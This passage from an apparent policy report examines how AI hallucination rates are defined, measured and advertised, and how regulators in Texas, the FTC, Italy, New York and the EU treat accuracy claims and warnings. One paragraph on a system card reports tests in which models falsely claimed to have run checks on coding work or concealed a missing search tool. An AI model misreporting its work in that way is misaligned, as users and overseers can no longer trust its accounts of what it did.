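A vendor could defend any of these. Kim and colleagues would leave out the hedged answers, and researchers on summarisation would include the unsupported ones. The rate per claim suits an editor who checks every sentence, while someone who acts on whole answers needs the rate per answer. If each claim has a probability *p* of being false, independently of the others, the chance that an answer with *k* claims contains at least one false claim is

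1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

At 1.5% per claim and ten claims per answer, that comes to 14%. In the example, the figure is only 11.6% because some of the false answers contain more than one false claim.

The reported rate also depends on the judge. An automated judge might miss 20 of the 100 false answers and wrongly flag 10 true ones. It would then report 90 errors, or 9%, which is close to the reviewers' 10% even though it misjudged 30 answers.

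The mix of questions in the test also affects the rate. Suppose a vendor asks 1,000 questions and gets 100 false answers, for an overall rate of 10%. Half the questions concern large listed companies and produce 10 of the false answers, while the other half concern small firms and produce 90. The rate is then 2% for large companies and 18% for small ones. A customer who asks about small firms four times out of five should expect about 15% of answers to be false.

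### How readers misread a 4% rate

Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, uses the calculation in the last row of the table for its best-known hallucination figure. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in business, law, health, software and other fields. The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the total number of incorrect answers, partial answers and abstentions. It therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one.

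Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4.2%. Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, called it the model "least likely to hallucinate", and Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, wrote that it hallucinates 4.2% of the time. That would mean 42 false answers to 1,000 questions. But the rate applies only to the questions the model doesn't answer correctly, so if it answers half of the 1,000 correctly, it gives 21 false answers.

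The same misreading can make another model look much worse than it is. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the benchmark on both accuracy, at 79%, and net score, at 67. The net score subtracts incorrect answers from correct ones, so the model must have answered about 12% of questions incorrectly. Dividing that by the 21% of questions it did not get right gives a hallucination rate of about 57%. A reader who thought the model had answered 57% of all questions incorrectly would overstate its error rate nearly fivefold.

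arrowtsx (2026), in *Bigger models are not the way*, reported rates of 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 28% for the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on this benchmark, and summed them up as GPT-5.5 hallucinating three times more. Whether it gives three times as many false answers depends on how much each model knows. If GPT-5.5 got 60 of 100 questions right and GLM-5.2 got 30, they would give about 34 and 20 false answers, which is less than twice as many.

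A weak model can also get a low hallucination rate by abstaining often. In June 2026, the lowest rate listed by Artificial Analysis was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. That result is reasonable for a test of when models abstain, but it would mislead a buyer who read the list as a ranking of reliability.

### Pieces Technologies and the "severe hallucination rate"

The best-known American dispute over an advertised hallucination rate involved claims about "severe" and "critical" errors. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts clinical summaries and notes inside hospitals' electronic health records. At least four major Texas hospitals used it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000 and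 a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001%. The two limits are equal, so a hospital could not learn from the figures alone how a critical error differed from a severe one.

Texas investigated under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act, a general consumer law that does not mention AI. The state alleged that the metrics were "likely inaccurate" and might have been unlawful. The two sides negotiated an assurance of voluntary compliance, a written promise that the state files in court. They filed it in late August 2024, according to Holland & Knight (2024), and Attorney General Ken Paxton announced it on September 18.

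Pieces denied any violation, and no court decided whether the rate was accurate. The Act allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024), but the assurance imposed no fine. The state released its claims over the metrics in return for the company's promises. Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately and that the agreement concerned only that rate. It also objected to the attorney general's press release, which had presented the case as a matter of patient safety.

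The assurance defines hallucination broadly, as the "phenomena of generative AI products creating an output that is incorrect or misleading", quoted in Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. This definition does not distinguish an invented diagnosis from a misread chart. Under the main remedy, if Pieces advertises a hallucination rate or similar metric, it must clearly and conspicuously disclose what the metric means and how the company calculated it. Alternatively, it can hire an independent auditor to substantiate its claims and keep its marketing consistent with the findings. It must also tell hospitals about known limitations and potentially harmful uses. The terms last five years, but the company can ask the state to rescind them after one.

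Pieces can therefore still advertise a hallucination rate and choose what "severe" means, provided that it explains its choice and the claim does not mislead. The state could bring the case without a better word than "hallucination", but its remedy requires the company to state the distinctions that the word leaves out.

### How many outputs a rate of 1 in 100,000 requires

A definition does not show that a rate is true, and very low rates need a great deal of evidence. Suppose the true rate of severe errors is *p* and reviewers check *n* independent outputs. The chance that they find no errors is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000 or more at 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5% when *p* is 0.00001:

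0.99999^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99999) ≈ 299,600

Under the statistical rule of three, if *n* checks find no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. A company that had checked 10,000 summaries and found no errors could claim a rate below about 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times higher than the advertised figure. If it had found a single severe error, it would need about 474,000 checks to support the advertised figure.

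Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries by the time of the settlement, but checking a large sample of them would be expensive. At five minutes each, 300,000 summaries would take clinicians 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person. An automated judge costs less, but its errors limit what the company can claim. If it misses half of all severe errors, a clean result on 300,000 summaries supports a claimed rate no lower than 2 in 100,000. Someone must also review its false alarms before the company can report zero severe errors, and there would be 300 of them if it wrongly flagged one sound summary in 1,000.

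A vendor can also make the claim much easier to meet by counting statements instead of summaries. If each summary contains 20 statements, 15,000 summaries supply the 300,000 checks. But 1 error per 100,000 statements means up to 1 flawed summary in 5,000, and the checks are not fully independent because errors in one summary often share a cause. A vendor may also count errors either before or after its own staff correct the drafts.

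Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a study, published in September 2026, of another hospital tool, a generative system built into health records. Twelve per cent is 12,000 times the rate that Pieces advertised, but both figures could be accurate for the same product if fewer than one hallucination in 12,000 were severe. Yesil Science also reports that doctors found the tool easy to use but that it ignored the vast majority of patients' records. A summary that leaves out an allergy may contain no false sentence, so a count of invented details would miss an omission that could harm the patient.

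### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

Some legal software vendors went further than Pieces and made absolute claims about hallucinations. In 2023, Casetext advertised that retrieval was "eliminating" hallucinations, Thomson Reuters claimed that its product avoided them, and LexisNexis described its legal citations as "hallucination-free". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) reports the first preregistered test of such tools, for which a Stanford team fixed its questions and methods before seeing the results.

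The test had 202 questions of four kinds: general legal research, questions tied to a particular jurisdiction or date, questions with a false premise, and simple factual recall. A response was correct if it was factually accurate and relevant, and grounded if its key claims cited authorities that supported them. It counted as hallucinated if it was incorrect or if it cited a source that did not support its claims. Refusals and answers with no supporting citation counted as incomplete.

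Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on 17% of the questions, and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI-Assisted Research on 33%. GPT-4, which had no legal database, hallucinated on 43%. Retrieval therefore helped, but no tool's rate was close to zero.

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same published hallucination rate, 17%, but Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI did so for only about 20% and gave incomplete responses to more than 60%. Excluding incomplete responses, the hallucination rate is 21% for Lexis+ AI and nearly half for Ask Practical Law AI.

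The vendors' objections to the study concerned how the rate was built. Thomson Reuters replied that its internal tests, based on the way customers used the Westlaw tool, showed accuracy of about 90%. This objection to the sample has some force, because the researchers chose questions meant to expose weaknesses. But outsiders could not check the 90% figure without the company's questions. The researchers had at first tested only Ask Practical Law AI, because Thomson Reuters had not given them access to the Westlaw tool. They added the Westlaw tool after the company relented.

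LexisNexis replied that it had promised hallucination-free linked citations and had never promised perfect answers. On that reading, the claim rules out fabrication, meaning invented cases, but doesn't cover source errors, so a link to a real judgment satisfies it even if the judgment says the opposite of the answer. A lawyer could easily have read "hallucination-free" more broadly. Separate names for the two errors would probably have changed what buyers understood, since "every linked case exists" is a narrower promise and much easier to check.

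These results describe products from 2024, which their makers have since rebuilt, so they are poor evidence of how the tools perform now. Newer independent tests set longer tasks. Artificial Analysis runs a version of a benchmark from the legal software company Harvey, with 120 private tasks in 24 areas of practice. Its current release checks every document the AI agent produces against the source files. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion. The score therefore depends on a judgment about severity, since a trivial slip does not cancel an otherwise good memo. The benchmark tests AI models in a common setting, so it does not replace a direct retest of the commercial research products.

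### What model launches measured in 2026

AI developers publish reports on a new model's tests and risks, called system cards, which are more careful than most advertising. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests factual accuracy on ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged an error. It reports how often Astra makes any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that the absolute rates do not represent ordinary use, because the conversations are unusually difficult.

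The selection can also affect the comparison between models. If two equally good models each get 10% of questions wrong, but not the same 10%, a test made entirely of the older model's errors would make the newer one look much more accurate. The effect is smaller when the flagged conversations come from many earlier models, and its size depends on how many came from the older model being compared.

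OpenAI reports deception in another chapter of the card. One test counts false reports about coding work, such as a claim to have run a check that was never run. Another removes the search tool from a task that needs it and counts how often the model fails to mention that the tool is missing. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed the coding test four times as often as Astra and the search test ten times as often. OpenAI's hallucination figures therefore exclude false reports of checks, one of the six causes of the false sentence about Brackwell Foods. A buyer who read only the "Hallucinations" chapter would miss the errors that matter most for an agent working unsupervised.

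Anthropic arranges its cards differently. According to hugobowne in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview separated factual hallucinations from hallucinations about the user's input and also tested resistance to false premises. In June, Anthropic placed hallucination beside sycophancy in the alignment assessment for Claude Sonnet 5 and described both as "markedly improved". The two companies use the same heading for different errors, so any comparison has to start with the individual tests.

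Google has favoured accuracy scores. Mashable reported in May 2026 that the company did not publish hallucination rates for its latest models. Google DeepMind (2025) had given Gemini 3 Pro a FACTS Score of 68.8%, which *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) calculates as the average of four tests. The model scored 83.8% when it could search the web, 76.4% when it answered from memory, 69.0% on supplied documents and 46.1% on questions about images. For a business that wants to process scanned forms, the last figure is far more informative than the average.

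Launch announcements often turn these results into percentage reductions, which adds another choice. AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%, new data shows* reports OpenAI's figures for three successive models, as graded by an AI system with web access:

| | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims | 1.1% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Responses with at least one major error | 7.3% | 8.8% | 5.8% |

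The newest of the three models cut incorrect claims by 47% and responses with a major error by 34% compared with GPT-5.1, and by 27% and 21% compared with GPT-5. A vendor could truthfully advertise any of these four figures. GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both measures, so part of the 47% reduction only reversed that decline.

OpenAI's later claims for GPT-5.5 Instant used two sets of prompts. Claimer's *Public evidence library* records 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions in medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in conversations that users had flagged. A 52.5% reduction could take a rate from 20% to 9.5% or from 1% to about 0.5%, and a hospital might accept a rate of 0.5% but not 9.5%.

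### Federal action on accuracy claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) regulates claims like these under a general ban on deceptive practices. A company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. If it says that tests prove a figure, it must have tests that do. The FTC judges an advertisement by what a reasonable member of its audience would take it to mean, so a technical definition in a footnote does not necessarily correct a misleading headline.

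The clearest case about an AI accuracy figure is the FTC's 2025 complaint against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content, little better than chance. Workado had said it developed the tool on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but according to the FTC, the underlying model had been trained to work well only on academic writing. The dispute was therefore largely about sampling, since a figure that might hold for academic essays was a poor guide to accuracy on blog posts. The final order imposed no fine, but it barred Workado from making claims about the tool's effectiveness without reliable evidence and required it to keep that evidence.

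The FTC also alleged that DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", had never tested whether its output matched the work of a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, and the FTC finalized the order in February 2025. In another case, the FTC alleged that the facial recognition company IntelliVision lacked evidence for its claims that its software was highly accurate and free of racial and gender bias.

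None of these cases depended on the word "hallucination", which supports the view that the law can do without the term. Workado's product sorted text and IntelliVision's matched faces, and the FTC asked both companies for evidence to support what they had told customers. An advertised hallucination rate would raise the same question of evidence, although the FTC would first have to establish what buyers understood the rate to count. Italy's competition authority has focused instead on whether companies warn users that AI output may be false.

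### The case for one number

Buyers still have good reasons to want a headline figure. A hospital manager with five bids cannot read five system cards and reconcile their definitions. A contract needs a threshold that both sides can check. Vendors also tend to work on whatever buyers compare, so a prominent score for false output gives them a reason to produce less of it. Without such a score, buyers will probably rely on general capability rankings or the most confident advertisement.

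Fuel economy labels are a useful precedent. Few drivers get exactly the mileage shown, but the labels still help them compare cars because the government prescribes the test. Model developers choose their own tests, so the argument for a single number is strongest when an independent body runs the same test on every product. AA-Omniscience comes fairly close to that. Across 86 models, scores on its public questions almost perfectly matched scores on its private ones, which suggests that developers had not inflated their results by training on the public set. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell although the models had not changed, so even this figure needs a version number.

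A combined score also sets the penalty for an error on the buyer's behalf. The AA-Omniscience net score adds one point for a correct answer and subtracts one for a false answer. A model like Fable 5.2, with 79 right and 12 wrong out of 100, therefore beats a more cautious model with 50 right and two wrong, by 67 points to 48. If a false answer instead loses *c* points, the scores become 79 − 12*c* and 50 − 2*c*, and the cautious model wins once *c* exceeds 2.9. A student revising for a quiz might set the penalty below that, while a pharmacist would set it far above. Artificial Analysis keeps the two parts separate in its overall index of model intelligence, where accuracy carries 10% of the weight and avoiding hallucination 5%, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

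A single hallucination rate is therefore most useful for drawing up a shortlist, as long as the vendor publishes the counts behind it. A buyer can then learn a good deal from a small test of its own. If a hospital checks 300 random summaries from its own records and finds no severe errors, it can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 1%. That limit is a thousand times higher than the rate Pieces advertised, but the hospital would know what it had counted as a severe error.

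## How consumer law turned the word into a duty to warn

Someone who opens a free chatbot on a phone has little to go on except what is on the screen. Between April and June 2025, Italy's competition authority, the Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato (AGCM), opened cases to examine whether chatbot companies warned users on screen that answers could be false. The cases were against the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the French developer Mistral AI, and ScaleUp, a Turkish company whose Nova AI app gives access to other companies' models. All three agreed to display warnings, and AGCM announced the outcome on 30 April 2026 in a press release, *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on "hallucination" risks*.

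### What DeepSeek's users saw

In the notice that opened the DeepSeek case, AGCM (2025) defined hallucinations as situations in which a model responds to a user's input with "inaccurate, misleading or invented" information. It used the same definition against Mistral and ScaleUp. The definition applies regardless of why an answer is false, whether it departs from a document or how confident it sounds. The false sentence about Brackwell Foods would therefore count as a hallucination whichever of the six routes produced it.

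DeepSeek's chat window carried the notice "AI-generated, for reference only". AGCM considered this too generic to alert an average consumer to hallucinations. The notice also appeared only in English, even to people who wrote in Italian and received replies in Italian. The homepage, sign-up page and log-in page had no warning. DeepSeek admitted in its terms of use that outputs "may contain errors or omissions", but the terms were also in English, and users had to scroll to the bottom of the homepage to find the link. DeepSeek replied that its users had enough information and that it already put a second notice on answers about sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance, but that notice was in English too.

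### Why choosing a free chatbot was a commercial decision

AGCM relied on three articles of the Consumer Code, Italy's general consumer statute. Article 20 prohibits unfair commercial practices, Article 21 covers misleading actions, and Article 22 covers misleading omissions. Broadly, a company breaks the rule on omissions if it leaves out information the average consumer needs to make an informed commercial decision, and the omission is likely to change that decision.

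AGCM argued that users made a commercial decision when they chose DeepSeek over a competitor, even though DeepSeek charged nothing. It cited a 2019 ruling by an administrative court in Rome, in a case about used-clothes collection, that such a decision does not require an exchange of goods for a price. Users who had not heard of hallucinations would choose in the mistaken belief that they could fully rely on the answers, and might then make decisions about their health, money or legal rights on the same basis.

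The comparison with competitors is the weaker part of this argument. Every chatbot can hallucinate, so a general warning gives nobody a reason to prefer one over another, and a well-defined hallucination rate would be more useful. In its final decision on DeepSeek, AGCM (2025) described the choice more broadly, as whether, when and how to use the service, and a general warning can help with that choice.

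Mistral and ScaleUp both argued that their users already knew about hallucinations. In its commitments form, *Formulario per la presentazione degli impegni*, Mistral called it common knowledge that all AI models can hallucinate. It also argued that it had not offered its chatbot, Le Chat, to Italian consumers until 29 May 2025, after AGCM had inspected the service. ScaleUp argued in *NOVA AI CHATBOX/INFORMATIVA SU "ALLUCINAZIONI"* that people who choose an app combining several models understand AI better than the average chatbot user. AGCM closed the cases without ruling on either company's argument about what users knew. If the companies were right, the new warnings mostly tell users what they already know.

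AGCM also had to defend its use of consumer law. AGCOM, the communications regulator, maintained that these chatbots worked as search engines and fell under the EU's Digital Services Act, which it enforces, a position it set out in a resolution on Mistral (AGCOM, 2025). AGCM tested the comparison by typing "Hi, how are you?" in Italian into Google and DeepSeek. Google returned results about a song by Dalida, while DeepSeek replied that it was well and asked how the user was. AGCM added that the Digital Services Act leaves consumer law in place anyway. The EU's AI Act could not have replaced consumer law here, because it did not itself oblige DeepSeek or ScaleUp to tell users about hallucinations, according to BDK Advokati's *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue* (2025).

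### What the companies promised

| | DeepSeek | Le Chat (Mistral) | Nova AI (ScaleUp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGCM accepted the promises on | 16 December 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 21 April 2026 |
| Main warning, translated | "AI-generated content. Always verify the accuracy of the answers, which may contain inaccuracies." | Website: "Le Chat can make mistakes. Check the answers. Learn more." App: "Possible errors in answers. Learn more." | "AI answers may not be accurate. Make sure to check the information is correct." |
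| Where it appears | Below the input box and on the sign-up page | Below the input box, before and after log-in | Below the input box on the website, above it in the app, and on the sign-up page |
| Who sees it in Italian in the chat | People who write in Italian | People whose browser or app is set to Italian | People with an Italian internet address |
| Time allowed | 90 days | One day for the website, one week for the app | 60 days |

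These warnings use ordinary language, and none contains the word "hallucination", which AGCM had introduced as technical jargon for the problem. AGCM praised DeepSeek's new text for using the word "always" and explicitly mentioning inaccuracies. In the Mistral decision, AGCM (2026) likewise approved of the plain reference to "errors".

All three warnings link to terms of service in Italian, which explain the risk in more detail. In its terms, Mistral advises users not to treat its output as their only source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice. Nova AI's terms prohibit commercial, medical and legal use, although AGCM had opened the case partly because people might use the app for such purposes. ScaleUp also promised to make clear that Nova AI is a single interface to several chatbots and does not combine their answers.

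The rules for choosing the warning's language differ. Le Chat follows the browser's language, so a person who writes in Italian from a browser set to English will see the warning in English, which was one of AGCM's complaints about DeepSeek. Mistral argued that its rule requires processing less personal data and keeps the interface from changing repeatedly for people who write in several languages.

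DeepSeek promised an extra notice at the end of answers on medical, legal and financial questions: "This answer is AI-generated. Check its accuracy." It was also the only company to promise technical work. DeepSeek (2025) named four types of error to reduce: search, rewriting, legal and behavioural hallucinations. Nobody else in the three cases divided the errors by type, and DeepSeek did not define its four. It plans first to filter out unreliable training data, then to train the model on specialised questions and answers while penalising hallucinations, and finally to give it access to live search results that favour authoritative sources.

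AGCM called these measures particularly important from a technological point of view, but they are hard to enforce. DeepSeek said it had already taken several of them, and users must turn on the search function themselves. The company must report that it has carried out the measures but, as PPC Land (2026) pointed out, it does not have to show that its error rate has fallen.

AGCM found no infringement in any of the cases and imposed no fines. A company that breaks its commitments faces a fine of €10,000 to €10 million, and for repeated breaches AGCM can suspend its business for up to 30 days. AGCM can also reopen a case if the facts change or the company supplied misleading information. The commitments bind only these three companies, although GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, reads the DeepSeek decision as a clear signal that AGCM favours permanent banners in the user's own language.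 The commitments do not settle whether a disclaimer helps a company accused of defamation or of breaking data protection law.

### New York's proposed notice

New York lawmakers have proposed a similar duty for a whole industry. The legislature passed the 30-line bill, A3411, on 9 March 2026, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill* (2026). The New York State Senate (2025) summarises it as requiring a conspicuous notice "reasonably calculated to consistently apprise the user" that the system's outputs may be inaccurate. The version introduced in January 2025 referred to outputs that might be "inaccurate and/or inappropriate", according to Byte Back's *Analyzing New York's Generative AI Warnings Bill*.

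The bill applies to owners, licensees and operators of generative AI systems, according to Alston & Bird (2026). It could therefore cover deployers, such as a bank that licenses a model for its customer service page, whereas the Italian cases concerned companies offering chatbots as their own products. Governor Kathy Hochul had not acted on the bill by 31 July 2026 (Entertainment Partners, *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Transparency Bill*, 2026). She has until the end of the year to decide, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026), and the duty would begin 90 days after she signed.

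A company could comply with the bill by displaying one sentence that never changes, which is less than Texas required of Pieces Technologies.

### Which errors a general warning helps users catch

A warning to check a chatbot's answers is most useful when the user can easily check them against an independent source. If a chatbot guesses wrongly that a regulator fined Brackwell Foods, the user can find the error by searching the regulator's records. A similar search will reveal an invented court case or book. If the chatbot links to a page about another firm, opening the link is enough to reveal the mistake. If its answer changes with the wording of the question, the regulator's records will show which answer is right.

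The warning is much less useful if the source is wrong, because checking an uncorrected news story may only make the user more confident. Leading questions are also difficult, because someone who asks why the regulator fined the company already believes it did and has little reason to check. If the chatbot falsely reports that it has searched the regulator's register, the user may think the answer has already been checked.

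When an AI system omits something or wrongly reports that nothing is wrong, the user has no suspicious claim to look up. A doctor would have to read the full record to discover that a medical summary had left out an allergy, and the summary was supposed to save that work.

The instruction to "always" check is also unrealistic. Suppose 5% of answers are false and checking any answer takes three minutes. Someone who asks 20 questions a day would spend an hour checking to find, on average, one error. Most people will check only some answers, and a banner that appears beside every answer does not help them choose which.

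### What experiments have found

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people respond to false AI output. It separates skepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures reviewed. However, nearly all the studies measured reliance and few measured skepticism directly, so it is often unclear whether people ignored a warning or noticed it and did not check the answer.

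The closest test of the Italian remedy is a randomised trial by Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026). Medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses, and only some saw the standard line "ChatGPT can make mistakes". The warning did not change how far they followed ChatGPT's advice. Mistral's new text is almost the same sentence, with an added instruction to check the answers, so the result is discouraging for the Italian remedy. It doesn't settle whether the remedy works, because the added instruction might matter and medical students may differ from ordinary consumers.

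Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested three methods on 400 people who used AI advice to answer law-school logic questions and estimate quantities in pictures: a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of words the model was uncertain about, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each method made people follow wrong advice less often in at least some conditions, but none generally made them better at telling good advice from bad. If 80 of 100 answers are right and a warning leads someone to reject 25 of the 100 at random, that person will, on average, avoid five wrong answers but also reject 20 right ones. In some conditions, people even became more confident after making poor decisions about whether to rely on the advice.

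A warning about AI may not protect people from a particular falsehood. Spearing and colleagues (2025) found that a warning about AI as a source reduced people's trust in it but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific AI-generated misinformation on their reasoning.

*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a small exploratory study, compared ways to display a disclaimer. In it, 52 people gave 378 ratings of short texts on finance, medicine and AI. The texts had no disclaimer, a small or bold one at the end, or a banner at the top. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 when there was none, 3.23 for small text, 3.26 for the banner and 3.40 for bold text. The differences were not statistically significant. The scale was probably a poor measure, since people reported a moderate influence even when there was no disclaimer.

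Some of Todkar's participants took a disclaimer as a sign that the AI was honest about its limits, and one said it increased their confidence. If that reaction is common, a warning could do harm, but a few written comments can't show how common it is. The participants were mostly highly educated, and the study did not measure whether anyone checked a claim.

More specific information has worked better. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) told people where an AI system tended to fail, which helped them detect errors in three kinds of task. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), who are not the team that devised the re-elicitation test, found that people relied less on wrong answers when those answers came with sources. Explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues consider targeted cues promising but caution that the evidence is limited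 and that no study compared high-risk and low-risk topics in the same experiment. There is therefore little direct evidence that DeepSeek's extra notice on medical, legal and financial answers works.

### One general warning or several specific ones

A single familiar warning has practical advantages. It fits on a phone screen, where Mistral said space was limited, and a regulator can check in a minute that it is there. It also covers errors the provider has not foreseen. A notice that warned only of invented citations would not cover a real judgment that the chatbot misreported, and users might assume that answers without a specific notice were safe.

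Those advantages do not depend on the word "hallucination". "Inaccuracies" could suggest little more than a wrong date, while "hallucination" may prepare people who know the term for an answer that is entirely made up, but it is jargon to everyone else. AGCM's preference for plain language is reasonable but largely untested, because none of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues list compared the two wordings.

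Specific warnings help users with limited time choose which answers to check. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions about companies, half concerned small firms, and these produced 90 of the 100 false answers. A user who checked 500 answers at random would look at about 50 false ones. A user who had seen the notice "This chatbot is often wrong about small companies" and checked the 500 answers about small firms would look at 90.

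A provider can also base a notice on what its software has recorded about an answer. It could display "No web search was run for this answer", or show the date of the page behind a claim. If a search of the regulator's register failed, the software could report the failure beside the answer, whatever the model had written. Such notices would address false reports of checks and outdated pages, two of the errors that a general banner handles worst. They would not catch a confident guess that left no trace in the software's records, so the general warning would still be useful. Blanchard and colleagues doubt that organisations will volunteer that they have no data behind an answer, which is a reason for regulators to ask them to disclose it.

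## Accuracy duties in AI and data protection rules

Some rules require an AI answer, or the system that produced it, to be accurate, rather than requiring a warning that the answer may be false. Of the five main texts from the EU, the United States and China, only the voluntary ones have a specific term for false AI output.

| Text | Word for false output | What it requires or recommends | Status |
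|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | None; it refers to "accuracy" and "errors" | An appropriate level of accuracy, for high-risk systems only | Binding, in stages |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | "Hallucinate" | Developers of the most powerful models consider this tendency when they look for sources of large-scale risk | Voluntary |
| NIST generative AI profile (2024) | "Confabulation" | Testing, monitoring, and checks of sources and citations | Voluntary |
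| China's interim measures on generative AI (2023) | None; they refer to "accuracy" and "false" information | Effective measures to make output more accurate and reliable | Binding since 15 August 2023 |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (2016) | None; it refers to "inaccurate" personal data | Accurate personal data, and reasonable steps to correct or erase inaccurate data | Binding since 25 May 2018 |

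### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's main accuracy duty depends on what a system is for. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity". High-risk systems include those used in recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring and law enforcement, and those in some regulated products, such as medical devices. Providers must state the level of accuracy, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use. Texas required a similar disclosure from Pieces Technologies.

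These duties do not yet apply. The Act originally set start dates in August 2026 and August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates of 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

An ordinary chatbot that answers a question about Brackwell Foods falls outside Article 15. *Accuracy paradox* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2026) criticises this gap because people also rely on chatbots for health advice and summaries of legal documents. The paper includes CV evaluation among the unregulated tasks, which is too broad because the Act treats systems intended for that purpose as high-risk.

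The transparency duties in Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and must mark synthetic content. Neither duty requires a warning about false answers, and someone who knows they are talking to a chatbot can still believe a false answer about, for example, a fine.

Duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers must document their models and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations carries systemic risk, a risk of large-scale harm. Its provider must assess and reduce that risk. The code of practice, which helps providers show that they comply, names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful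 manipulation.

Li and colleagues object that hallucination is missing from this list. The code does mention a tendency to "hallucinate", but only as one of many traits that could contribute to a systemic risk. A developer might therefore have to consider whether false output could help cause a disaster, but the code gives them no reason to worry about a single false sentence about a company.

### NIST's "confabulation" and China's "accuracy"

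NIST's profile, published in July 2024, is a voluntary guide to the risks of generative AI. It defines confabulation as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users, and notes that people commonly call this hallucination or fabrication. The definition also covers output that departs from the user's input or contradicts the system's earlier output. This is much broader than Kim and colleagues' definition of confabulation as a wrong answer that persists through every rewording. A footnote reports the concern that "hallucination" and "fabrication" make software sound human. "Confabulation" is open to the same objection, because doctors use it for false memories that a patient sincerely believes.

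NIST uses "confabulation" instead of the popular word "hallucination" and lists it as one of 12 risks in the profile. It keeps the category fairly broad, but puts excessive reliance on AI under a separate heading about how people and AI systems work together, and uniform output under another about bias.

China's April 2023 draft rules would have required generated content to be true and accurate. The final measures are much less strict, requiring providers of services to the public to take effective steps, suited to the type of service, to improve accuracy and reliability. The change matters because providers can show what they did to reduce errors, though none could guarantee that every answer is true. A court in Hangzhou has since drawn on the measures in a suit against an AI provider.

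### False statements about people

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people, not companies, so Brackwell Foods has no claim under it. But suppose the chatbot writes "The regulator fined Anna Brackwell, the founder of Brackwell Foods, for fraud in 2023". Anna Brackwell, also fictional, would be an identifiable person, so the GDPR's accuracy principle would apply to data about her.

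Article 5 requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, to keep the data accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that is inaccurate for the purpose it serves. Brackwell has a right to correction under Article 16 and a right under Article 15 to a copy of her data and any available information about its source. Breaches of the accuracy principle carry fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

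The UK has the same principle, and its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warns against confusing it with "statistical accuracy". The ICO's *Generative AI third call for evidence* uses that term for how well a system's output matches correctly labelled test data. A chatbot could be right 99% of the time and Brackwell could still have grounds for complaint, because she objects to one sentence about her. A low hallucination rate might help the provider show that it had taken reasonable steps, but it would not make that sentence accurate.

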